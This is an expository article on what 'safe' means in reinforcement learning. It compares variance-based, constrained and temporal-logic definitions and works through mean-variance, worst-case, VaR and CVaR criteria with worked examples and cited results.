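# What "safe" means for learning systems: performance variance, operational constraints and temporal-logic specifications compared

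## What do "safety" and "risk" mean for a system that learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have applied it to robots, power grids, financial trading and games. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose mistakes can do harm, such as breaking a machine, bankrupting a firm or injuring a person. Researchers in this field agree that a good average score is not enough, but they disagree on what else to require. They use the word "safe" for properties as different as steady performance, a cap on collisions and a proof that a forbidden event never occurs.

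### The basic model

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then pays a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of each action in each state. One full run, the sequence of states and actions that occurred, is a trajectory $\tau$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes its probability as a product over the steps. With the rewards left out, and with $\rho_0$ for the distribution of starting states, the formula is

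$$p(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, $G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. The return is random because chance enters at every step. Its average over all trajectories is the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)]$, and standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes it. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the return from the expected return, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), from which much of the field takes its vocabulary, uses "return" for the average.

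Many safety methods add a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$, which records undesired events, for example 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the cost is kept separate to distinguish what the designer wants from what must not happen.

An agent also operates in two phases. During learning it explores, trying actions whose results it does not yet know, and during deployment it applies the policy it has learned. An agent that never crashes in deployment may have crashed many times during learning, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real helicopter. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) makes the related point that the standard objective, maximising expected return, does not account for whether the exploration or the decisions along the way are safe.

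### Why a good average can include a disaster

Suppose a warehouse robot must commit to one of two routes. The slow route earns a return of 100 on every run. The fast route earns 110 on 999 runs out of 1,000, and on the remaining run the robot crashes, with a return of −5,000. The expected return of the fast route is

$$0.999 \times 110 - 0.001 \times 5000 = 104.89.$$

An agent that maximises expected return therefore takes the fast route, even though its owner should expect about ten crashes over 10,000 runs. The fast route is the correct solution to the problem the designer set.

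Raising the penalty above 9,890 would make the slow route better on average in this case, so the robot's behavior depends on whether the designer happened to choose 9,000 or 10,000. Bista warns that penalties rarely guarantee safety, because an agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer has scaled the penalty badly, or if its estimates are wrong in situations it has seldom met.

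### Harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty

The calculation above puts the crash and a slow delivery on one numerical scale, without treating them as different kinds of outcome. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) proposed a general definition of safety that distinguishes the two. They judged that existing notions of safety in machine learning were either intuitive or tied to one application, and they adapted a definition that Moeller and colleagues had developed for engineering in general.

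Varshney and Alemzadeh start by defining harm as an unwanted outcome whose cost to people exceeds some threshold. An outcome below the threshold may be annoying or expensive, but it is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected value of the cost, and assumes that the probabilities of the outcomes are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, when those probabilities are unknown or only partly known. They define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. They acknowledge that some decision theorists reject the distinction between the two and hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, but they keep it.

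The warehouse example gives the crash probability as 0.001, but a learning robot would have to estimate it from its own runs. After 500 runs on the fast route, the chance that it has seen no crashes is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. If so, its records would show a reward of 110 for every run, and averaging them would not reveal the danger.

Varshney and Alemzadeh raise the same difficulty as a general objection to the usual practice of minimising average error on a set of examples. The examples may come from a different population than the cases the system will handle in use. They may also include none from whole regions of possible cases, where the system's output depends only on the assumptions built into the model. And a deployed system handles a finite number of cases, so its actual losses can be much worse than the average it minimises, even when it minimises that average perfectly. A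 low average error over many cases does not protect a patient who receives a single, wrong diagnosis.

The definition's weakness is that someone has to set the threshold, as Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge. They compare road traffic, where society tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, with commercial aviation, where the figure is in the tens.

### How official texts define the words

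Standards bodies have built this social judgement into their definition of safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, which guides people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A product that is safe in this sense still carries some risk. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats the definition for energy storage systems and adds that the intolerable level has to be defined case by case.

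Guide 51 and the EU AI Act define risk in almost the same words. The Act's version, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Article 3 has no entry for "safety" alone, but it does define a "serious incident", which includes death, damage to property and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Such breaches fit the definition of risk awkwardly. The project page *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that a product of probability and severity suggests measurement, while risks to fundamental rights call for a qualitative judgement.

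Guide 51 and the AI Act also don't specify how to combine probability and severity. Varshney and Alemzadeh use the expected value, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 5. A regulator could just as well cap the probability of any death, whatever the expected loss. Part of the confusion in the literature comes from the word "risk" rather than "safety". Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists among its technical meanings an unwanted event, the cause of the event, its probability, and its statistical expectation. Many of the reinforcement learning works that García and Fernández cover use another meaning, the variance of the return, which measures how widely results scatter around their average.

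### How the field divided the word

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints during the ...". Each "and/or" allows either option or both, so the definition covers nine combinations of requirement and timing. It could include a method that performs reasonably after training but has no safety constraints, as well as one that respects strict constraints from the first step of training onward.

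In their survey, García and Fernández sort the methods into two branches. Methods in one branch change what the agent maximises, using four groups of criteria: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and "other", which consists mostly of measures borrowed from finance. The table applies one example from each group to the warehouse robot, alongside the ordinary average.

| Criterion | What the agent looks for | Route |
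|---|---|---|
| Average only | highest $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$ | fast |
| Worst case | highest value of the worst return that can occur | slow |
| Risk-sensitive | highest $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \beta\,\omega$, with $\omega$ a measure of risk, here the variance | slow, once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.0002 |
| Constrained | highest $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$ among policies that respect a limit, here on crash probability | fast if the limit is 0.001 or higher, otherwise slow |
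| Other, here value-at-risk | highest return that at least 95% of runs reach | fast |

The last row shows that a risk criterion can fail to account for the harm at issue. Value-at-risk is a standard tool for cautious investors, yet at the 95% level it favours the fast route, because a crash on one run in a thousand is too rare to affect it.

The worst-case criterion has the opposite fault, because it ignores probability and would give up any amount of average return to avoid an event that may never happen. García and Fernández reprint an example by Heger in which, apart from a term common to both, one policy averages 311 and another 310, with worst outcomes of 44 and 310 respectively. Choosing the second policy seems reasonable here because it lowers the average by only one point, but the criterion would choose it however large the difference. Gaskett tested a worst-case learning method in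 a simulated world with cliffs and an element of chance, and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. A second version of the criterion applies when the designer does not know the transition probabilities exactly. The agent then maximises its average return under the least favourable model in a given set. This version addresses epistemic uncertainty, which the average, the variance and value-at-risk all ignore when the agent computes them from a single estimated model.

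The survey's other branch covers methods that keep the objective and change how the agent explores. A common exploration rule has the agent take a random action now and then, which can crash a helicopter. García and Fernández argue that an agent with no outside knowledge cannot avoid every bad state, because it has to visit a state to learn that it is bad. The remedies they review supply outside knowledge: examples that give the agent a reasonable starting point, a policy derived from a teacher's demonstrations, or a teacher's advice during learning. A good starting point is not enough, since the agent will still explore beyond it. Some methods also use a measure of risk to decide which actions to try.

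Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach and collected definitions of safety. Their list has five entries:

- the dictionary sense, being protected from danger or unlikely to cause it;
- the everyday sense in Wikipedia, which includes controlling recognised dangers until the risk is acceptable;
- never reaching a state that humans have labelled unsafe;
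- acting, reasoning and generalising in accordance with human desires;
- being able to get back to each visited state from any other, so that errors stay reversible.

Only the entries on labelled states and on reversibility translate directly into the terms of an MDP, and even these two can classify the same behaviour differently. Gluing two parts together is irreversible but harmless, while a robot that strikes a worker and then drives back to its starting point may have reversed every change that its model represents. The notion of reversibility comes from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which was a response to a practical problem with earlier exploration methods. Those methods assumed that the agent could always get from any state to any other, but most physical systems would break long before they had explored enough.

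Labelled states remain in wide use, but recent papers define the labels differently. *SafeAdapt* (2026) divides states into safe and unsafe, and calls a policy safe if, in deployment, it selects a safe action wherever an unsafe one is available. A safe action is one that guarantees a safe next state. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the limits now from states from which the policy will continue to satisfy them. A car travelling at full speed ten metres from a wall belongs only to the first set, because it has not hit anything yet but is about to.

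### Three families of definitions

Bista counts seven notions of safety in current use and says that treating safety as one concept is a common mistake. Many of the definitions fall into three groups, according to what they restrict.

Under the performance-variance definition, a system is safe if its return varies little from run to run, or if its worst runs are not too bad. The usual measures are variance and conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a given share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of runs.

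Under the **operational constraints** definition, a system is safe if its behaviour stays within limits that the designer sets separately from the reward. In a constrained MDP, for example, the agent maximises expected return subject to limits on cost.

A temporal-logic specification defines a system as safe if the events in its runs obey a formal rule about order and timing, such as "never enter the aisle before the light is green".

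García and Fernández's classification has no branch for temporal logic, which comes from the separate tradition of program verification. In that tradition, "safety" has its own technical meaning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes it as a guarantee that something bad will not happen. The bad thing can be anything that a finite sequence of events is enough to establish, even if it injures no one. If the warehouse robot enters the aisle on a red light, it has broken the rule, even if it hits nothing and its return is normal.

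### The dispute over the word "safe"

People whose main concern is AI that could endanger humanity as a whole have criticized this looseness. They object that a paper can use "safe" throughout without making clear which harm the work is meant to prevent, or why "safe" is the right name for the property. They also worry that a large literature on everyday accidents may make it seem that researchers are doing more about the gravest dangers than they are.

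Definitions of safety for learning systems often leave out the specific harm on purpose. A method that keeps a cost below a limit works the same way whether the cost counts collisions or late data packets, and the engineer who applies it decides what the cost represents. A careful paper does state the form of the guarantee precisely enough for a reader to check. *SafeAdapt* does this with its definition of a safe policy. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold, and notes that a small expected cost would not ensure this.

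They are also conditional, and the word "safe" alone leaves out the condition. A policy that respects its cost limit is safe only to the extent that the cost records the harm that matters, which the method's proof does not establish. The complaint is justified on this point. The worry about the gravest dangers is harder to settle with a definition. Varshney and Alemzadeh's concept of harm has a lower threshold but no upper one, so it covers both a broken arm and a catastrophe. But a method can take a catastrophe into account only if someone has first expressed it as a reward, a cost or a rule about events.

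In Guide 51, which is older than most of these papers, ISO and IEC advise drafters to avoid "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds no information, because readers are likely to take it as an assurance that no risk exists. They recommend naming the objective instead, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". Learning methods could be named the same way, though their titles would be a few words longer. "Keeps expected collisions per run below 0.001" is clumsy, but a buyer could see from it what to ask about the method.

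## When is variability in performance a risk?

Under the performance-variance definition, a system is safe if its return differs little from run to run. Reinforcement learning papers use "variance" for several quantities, but this definition concerns only the variance of the return between runs.

Suppose an engineer has finished training a robot and lets it run the same policy 10,000 times. The returns differ, because chance enters at every step, and their variance is

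$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(G - \mathbb{E}_\pi[G])^2\big].$$

The safety definition restricts how much a single policy's return varies from run to run. If an engineer trained a robot ten times from scratch, with different random numbers each time, they would probably get ten different policies. The spread of those policies' average returns shows how dependable the training method is, but each policy might still earn exactly the same return on every run.

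The word "variance" can also describe training. Many methods improve a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise the return fastest. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these estimates have high variance when a method computes them from complete sample runs alone. This variance slows learning, but it doesn't describe the finished policy.

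Measuring the variability of a finished policy requires a choice between the variance of the whole return and the variance of the reward at a single step. A machine whose reward alternates between 0 and 10 has a per-step variance of 25, but its total over 100 steps is always 500, so the variance of its return is zero. Prashanth and Fu use both measures and leave open which one suits a given problem.

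### Putting variance into the objective

The oldest way to take variance into account comes from Markowitz, who proposed it for investment portfolios in 1952. Applied to an MDP, it asks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. The difficulty is choosing $\beta$. For the warehouse robot, whose fast route has a variance of about 26,086, the choice of route turns on whether $\beta$ is above or below roughly 0.0002, and few warehouse owners could say which side of that number expresses their attitude to crashes.

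A second version maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$ subject to $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G) \le v$. Prashanth and Fu consider such a limit easier to interpret in many applications. In traffic control, for example, it would cap how much drivers' delays vary.

Howard and Matheson introduced a third criterion in 1972, which applies an exponential function to the return before averaging. With a parameter $\eta > 0$ for an agent that dislikes risk, the agent maximises

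$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-\eta G}\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G) + O(\eta^2).$$

The left-hand side is a certainty equivalent, the fixed return that the criterion ranks equal to the uncertain one. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm as power series gives the right-hand side, which shows that for small $\eta$ the criterion is close to Markowitz's, with $\beta = \eta/2$. Sign conventions differ between papers, and sometimes within one. For example, García and Fernández state that a positive parameter means risk aversion, but in their exponential formula a positive parameter rewards variability.

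The two criteria diverge for larger $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.002$, the first two terms of the expansion give a value of about 79 for the fast route, while the full formula gives about −1,564 because the exponential weights a return of −5,000 very heavily. The omitted terms contain everything about the distribution that the variance leaves out, including how lopsided it is.

### Why the best trade-off is hard to find

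Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, used a two-stage example to show how strangely a variance limit can make an agent behave. The agent can stop at once with a reward of 0 or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the gamble, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a certain reward of 1. The agent must maximize its average return while keeping the variance of that return at zero.

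If the policy looks only at the current state, the agent has to stop immediately and earn nothing, because the second reward after a gamble would be independent of the first and could not cancel its variation. A policy that remembers the first reward can take the gamble, then choose a second reward of 1 if the first was 0, or 0 if the first was 1. Its return is then 1 on every run, so the variance is zero.

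The agent turns down a free reward of 1 because it has already received 1. If it took the 1 in both cases, its return would be 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. It would never earn less than under the zero-variance policy, and it would earn more on half of the runs. The limit lowers the agent's average return by 0.5 without preventing any worse outcome. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note more generally that a decision maker who has done unexpectedly well early on may seek losses later to keep the variance down.

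The example also breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most methods for solving MDPs depend. According to the principle, the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. A planner can therefore work backwards from the last step and settle each state once. After a gamble that paid 1, however, the best remaining plan taken by itself is to accept another 1, while the best overall plan is to refuse it. The reason is visible when the variance is split according to the first reward $R_0$:

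$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid R_0)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid R_0]\big).$$

A planner could reduce the first term one branch at a time. The second term measures how far apart the branches are, so the right action after a win depends on what the agent would have done after a loss.

Measuring the variance of a given policy is much easier. If $J(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $U(s)$ the expected square of the return, then the variance is $U(s) - J(s)^2$, and $U$ satisfies an equation that links each state to the next:

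$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, J(s') + \gamma^2\, U(s')\big].$$

A learner can estimate both quantities from experience. Sobel derived a recursive equation for the variance in 1982, but Prashanth and Fu explain that it lacks monotonicity, meaning that lowering the variance from a later state does not necessarily lower the variance of the whole run. This rules out policy iteration, the standard method of improving a policy state by state.

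Mannor and Tsitsiklis then proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ can be divided into two groups with the same sum. For example, 3, 4, 5 and 6 can be divided this way because 3 + 6 = 4 + 5, but 2, 3 and 7 cannot.

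The proof turns any such list into an MDP. With probability 1/2 the run ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through $n$ states in order, and in state $i$ it chooses a reward of either $+r_i$ or $-r_i$. Because half the runs have a return of 0, the variance is zero only if the rewards in the other runs also add up to 0. That requires the numbers with a plus sign and the numbers with a minus sign to have equal sums. A fast method for deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore also be a fast method for solving the puzzle.

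The hardness proof assumes that the planner knows every probability and reward, so the difficulty does not come from learning. It does depend on large numbers. When all rewards are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$ and a run lasts $T$ steps, the running total can take at most $2KT + 1$ values. A planner can add this total to the state and, for some versions of the problem, find an exact answer by linear programming. With $K = 10$ and $T = 100$, each original state has up to 2,001 possible totals. Recording the same rewards to three decimal places multiplies that number by about 1,000. For a general variance limit, Mannor and Tsitsiklis found only an approximate algorithm of this kind. If the policy can depend only on the time and the current state, the problem remains hard even with small numbers.

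### The exponential criterion avoids the difficulty

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the rewards an agent has already received multiply the value of every available action by the same factor and don't change which action is best. In the two-stage example, an agent with Howard and Matheson's criterion takes the second 1 whatever happened before, and solving a modified version of Bellman's equation gives its optimal policy. Discounting gives later rewards smaller weights in the exponent, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as the run goes on and its best policy changes with time. García and Fernández give this as one reason why few learning algorithms have used the criterion.

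Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, put the same product to a different use. They want a system to stay within a set of safe states. If $d(s)$ is the probability that the next state after $s$ is also safe, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is an average of products of these probabilities, which they write as the exponential of a sum of logarithms:

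$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log \mathbb{E}^{*}\Big[\exp\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log d(s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^{*}$ averages over runs of a modified process that moves only between safe states. The highest possible value of $\lambda$ is 0. A system that stays safe with probability 0.999 at each step has a $\lambda$ of about −0.001 and a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. An emergency controller learns to maximise $\lambda$, assuming that the regular controller, which handles performance, takes the worst actions available.

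Lin and colleagues tested the method against others in a grid world and in a simulated driving task called CarGoal. Their approach shows that a "risk-sensitive" criterion need not concern variability in performance. In their formula, the exponential accounts for survival, and the cost of operation is a separate, ordinary average. The limit describes how quickly the chance of survival shrinks in the long run, so it gives little information about the first few steps.

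### What later algorithms achieve

Researchers cannot efficiently solve every case exactly, so most have settled for a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy might be better. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) cites Tamar and colleagues (2012) for explicit locally optimal solutions for the variance of the return. The 2012 method adjusts the policy's parameters along an estimated gradient and replaces the strict variance limit with a penalty that grows as the variance rises above the limit.

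Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, found an algorithm that reaches the global optimum for the long-run variance of the reward at a single step. The alternating machine described above would be highly variable by that measure. Their result leaves open the problem for the variance of the whole return.

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, took up that problem for runs of fixed length. They use the fact that the variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number $y$, and that the smallest value occurs when $y$ is the mean. The objective then becomes a double maximisation:

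$$\max_\pi \big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G)\big\} = \max_y \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G - \beta\,(G - y)^2\big].$$

For a fixed target $y$, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP, so Bellman's principle applies again. The planner adds one number to the state, the remaining distance to the target, and applies a penalty of $\beta$ times its square at the end of the run. The algorithm computes the average return of the current policy, makes that average the new target, solves the inner problem, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

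Xia and Yu prove that this procedure reaches a local optimum after a finite number of rounds, and that the optimum is global under an additional condition. In their numerical tests, it found the global optimum for portfolio selection and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management.

The two-stage gamble shows how the procedure can get stuck. Suppose $\beta = 3$ and the procedure starts with the policy that always takes the second 1. The target is that policy's average return, 1.5. Against this target, a total of 2 scores $2 - 3 \times 0.25 = 1.25$ and a total of 1 scores 0.25. The agent should therefore keep taking the 1 after a win, and the procedure stops with a mean-variance value of 0.75. The policy that evens out its rewards has a higher value, 1, but the procedure will not find it from this starting point. Most owners would still prefer the policy with the lower value,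 because it never earns less than the other.

Xia and Yu show that an agent with a weighted objective like this one never needs to choose at random. Under a variance limit, choosing at random can increase the agent's expected reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider one action whose reward has a mean and variance of 0, another whose reward has a mean and variance of 1, and a variance limit of 1/2. An agent that must commit to one action has to take the first and gets no reward. If it instead takes the second action on a quarter of its runs, the overall variance is about 0.44, which is within the limit. But the reward on those runs still has a variance of 1, which the limit would rule out if the agent took the second action every time.

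### Good surprises and steady harm

The main objection to variance as a measure of safety is that it counts unexpectedly good results as risk but ignores harm that happens on every run. A robot that scrapes the same shelf on every run and always gets a return of 90 has a variance of zero. Variance is also a poor guide to how bad the bad runs are. The warehouse robot's fast route has an average return of 104.89 and a standard deviation of about 161.5. A coin toss between returns of −57 and 266 has the same average and standard deviation, to the nearest whole number, but it can't produce a loss of 5,000 as the fast route can. García and Fernández also warn that variance can understate rare, severe events.

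Di Castro and colleagues describe a case in which variance and danger move in opposite directions. A gambler wins or loses one dollar on each fair bet and has to stop when the money is gone. Suppose the danger is going bankrupt within ten bets. A gambler who starts with one dollar has about a 75% chance of going bankrupt, and the variance of the winnings is about 4.2, because most of these games end early. A gambler who starts with eleven dollars cannot go bankrupt in ten bets, but the variance is 10. Ranking the two positions by variance would therefore make the safer one look more dangerous.

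One reply is that the mean-variance objective also includes the mean. A robot that always earns 90 scores worse than one that always earns 100, so the objective does discourage steady harm, provided that the reward records it. If the reward omits the scraped shelf, no other criterion based on the return will reflect it either. A limit on variance alone does less to discourage steady harm, since a robot that always earns 90 has zero variance and fully satisfies the limit.

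In some applications, performance that is better than expected is unwelcome, as is performance that is worse. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a process that deposits material on manufactured components, where the maker wants a thick layer but also wants the components to be alike. Xia and Yu give the example of fairness between customers in a queue. Variance is the right measure in these cases, although "consistency" might be a better word than "safety" for what it measures.

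Treating variance as risk can also be defended when returns follow a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve). The mean and variance then determine the whole distribution, so reducing the variance at a given mean always makes the bad runs less bad. García and Fernández report that Sato and colleagues built a learning method on this assumption, but object that the assumption does not hold in most situations. It does not hold for a robot that nearly always succeeds but occasionally crashes.

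The remaining reply is to concede the point and measure only the bad side of the distribution, which the next few criteria do.

### The worst return

The most cautious of these criteria ranks policies by their worst possible return. In Heger's example, it selects a policy whose average return is one point below the best available but whose worst case is much better. That policy's average and minimum returns are both $310 + 2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so it must earn the same on every run, and a strict variance limit would select it too. The two criteria disagree about the two-stage gamble. Always taking the second 1 gives a worst return of 1, the same as evening out the returns, so the worst-case criterion gives the agent no reason to throw a reward away.

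Heger also proposed a learning rule for the criterion. The agent keeps an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of the return that it can be sure of after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and updates it after each step:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big).$$

The estimate can only decrease, so a single slip permanently lowers an action's estimate, even if the next thousand attempts go well. This helps explain the extreme pessimism Gaskett found when he tested this rule. Where every available move carries a small chance of a fall, every move has the same terrible worst case, and the estimates no longer help the agent choose between them.

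Gaskett tried a compromise in which the agent looks ahead to a weighted mixture of the best and worst next actions. García and Fernández report that with equal weights this rule was about as pessimistic as Heger's, although the agent now sometimes reached its goal. Heger's own remedy was to ignore returns whose probability falls below a chosen threshold, an idea that leads to value at risk.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

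At the 95% level, value at risk (VaR) is the highest return that at least 95% of runs reach. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 5%. Papers that measure costs or losses instead of returns look at the highest 5%. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) does this, and notes that a limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, which limits the probability of exceeding some cost.

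Suppose a robot earns 100 on 90% of its runs, 60 on 6%, 0 on 3% and −500 on the remaining 1%. Its average return is 88.6. At least 95% of runs reach 60, but only 90% reach 100, so the VaR is 60. The worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% at −500, the 3% at 0, and one of the six percentage points at 60:

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \frac{0.01 \times (-500) + 0.03 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 60}{0.05} = -88.$$

If the worst outcome were −5,000 instead of −500, the VaR would still be 60, while the CVaR would drop to −988. This sensitivity to the size of the worst losses is the main argument for CVaR over VaR. For the warehouse robot, VaR at the 95% level favoured the fast route, but CVaR favours the slow one because its worst 5% of runs average 100, compared with 7.8 for the fast route.

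Whether the robot takes the fast route depends on how rare the crash is. If the fast route led to fewer than about one crash in 10,000 runs, its CVaR would exceed 100 and the robot would take it. A designer who cares about rarer crashes has to average over a smaller share of runs.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that makes CVaR easier to optimise. For returns and a worst share $q$, such as 0.05, it reads

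$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(G) = \max_y \Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

and the VaR is a value of $y$ that achieves the maximum. With $y = 60$, the example again gives −88. Xia and Ma note the resemblance to the formula for variance with a target $y$. In both cases the planner fixes an auxiliary number, solves a simpler problem, and then looks for the best value of that number.

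CVaR is also what mathematicians call a coherent risk measure, and VaR is not. Di Castro and colleagues list the four conditions for a measure $f$ of random losses:

- monotonicity: a loss that is always smaller has a smaller risk;
- translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk;
- positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk;
- convexity: a mixture of two losses is no riskier than the corresponding average of their separate risks.

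VaR can violate convexity. Suppose an owner can put a load worth 100 on one robot or split it evenly between two, and each robot independently has a 4% chance per day of losing everything it carries. With the whole load on one robot, the loss is 0 on 96% of days, so the VaR at the 95% level is 0. With the load split, at least one robot fails on about 7.8% of days, so the VaR rises to 50. By this measure, splitting the load is riskier. The CVaR at the same level falls from 80 to about 52, which is consistent with the usual reason for not relying on a single robot.

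Mean-variance violates a different condition, monotonicity. In its usual form, monotonicity requires that a policy not rank below another if its losses are never larger and sometimes smaller. In the two-stage gamble, always taking the second 1 never earns less than evening out and sometimes earns more, but mean-variance ranks it lower when $\beta$ is above 2.

Coherence is not a complete test of a safety measure. Di Castro and colleagues use the example of a gambler to argue that some real risks, such as the chance of bankruptcy, are not convex. They propose learning the risk function from data instead.

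### Why an agent may abandon its plan midway

The four conditions apply to a single random loss evaluated at one moment, so they do not ensure that an agent will still prefer its original plan later. Suppose a robot finds its aisle clear on 95% of runs and earns a return of 100. On the other 5%, the aisle is blocked, and the robot can either wait for someone to clear it, for a return of 10, or squeeze past, for a return of 50 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1.

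Before the run starts, the worst 5% of runs are exactly those with a blocked aisle. In those runs, squeezing past gives an average return of $0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 100 = 35$, and waiting gives 10. A robot that maximises the CVaR of the worst 5% therefore plans to squeeze past. If it applies the same criterion to what lies ahead when it meets a blocked aisle, it waits instead, because the worst 5% of outcomes from squeezing past are all −100, against 10 for waiting. The robot has learned nothing that its plan had not allowed for. Its choice changes because it now takes the worst 5% of the outcomes that can follow the blockage, rather than the worst 5% of all runs.

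This is called time inconsistency, and mean-variance has the same problem. An agent that reconsidered the two-stage gamble after winning would take the second 1. If the robot changes its plan whenever it meets a blocked aisle, the overall CVaR is 10 rather than 35.

A designer can keep the robot to the original plan by storing the cost incurred so far in its state, as Chow and colleagues do. Other researchers nest the criterion, applying CVaR at each stage to the CVaR of the next stage. The nested version would make the robot plan to wait from the beginning. Its plans are consistent, but the resulting number is harder to explain to an owner because it is no longer the average over the worst 5% of complete runs.

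### What limits on the worst runs cost in practice

Chow and colleagues tested their learning methods on two simulated problems. In the first, a buyer has up to 20 steps to make a purchase. The price starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Each step of waiting costs 0.1, and later costs count for slightly less. The limit was either a CVaR (the average cost of the costliest 5% of runs) of at most 3, or a chance of at most 5% that the cost reaches 3. After training, they ran each learned policy 10,000 times. The table gives the results for their policy gradient methods, which learn from complete runs, and their actor-critic methods, which also learn to predict future costs.

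| Method | Limit | Average cost | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.343 | 0.346 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 0.753 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

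Both families of algorithms, actor-critic and policy gradient, met the CVaR limit. Actor-critic reduced the CVaR by a third and raised the average cost by 21%. Policy gradient raised the average cost by 70% and brought the CVaR down to 2.0, when 3 would have been enough. Chow and colleagues attribute this excess caution to the algorithm settling on a local optimum.

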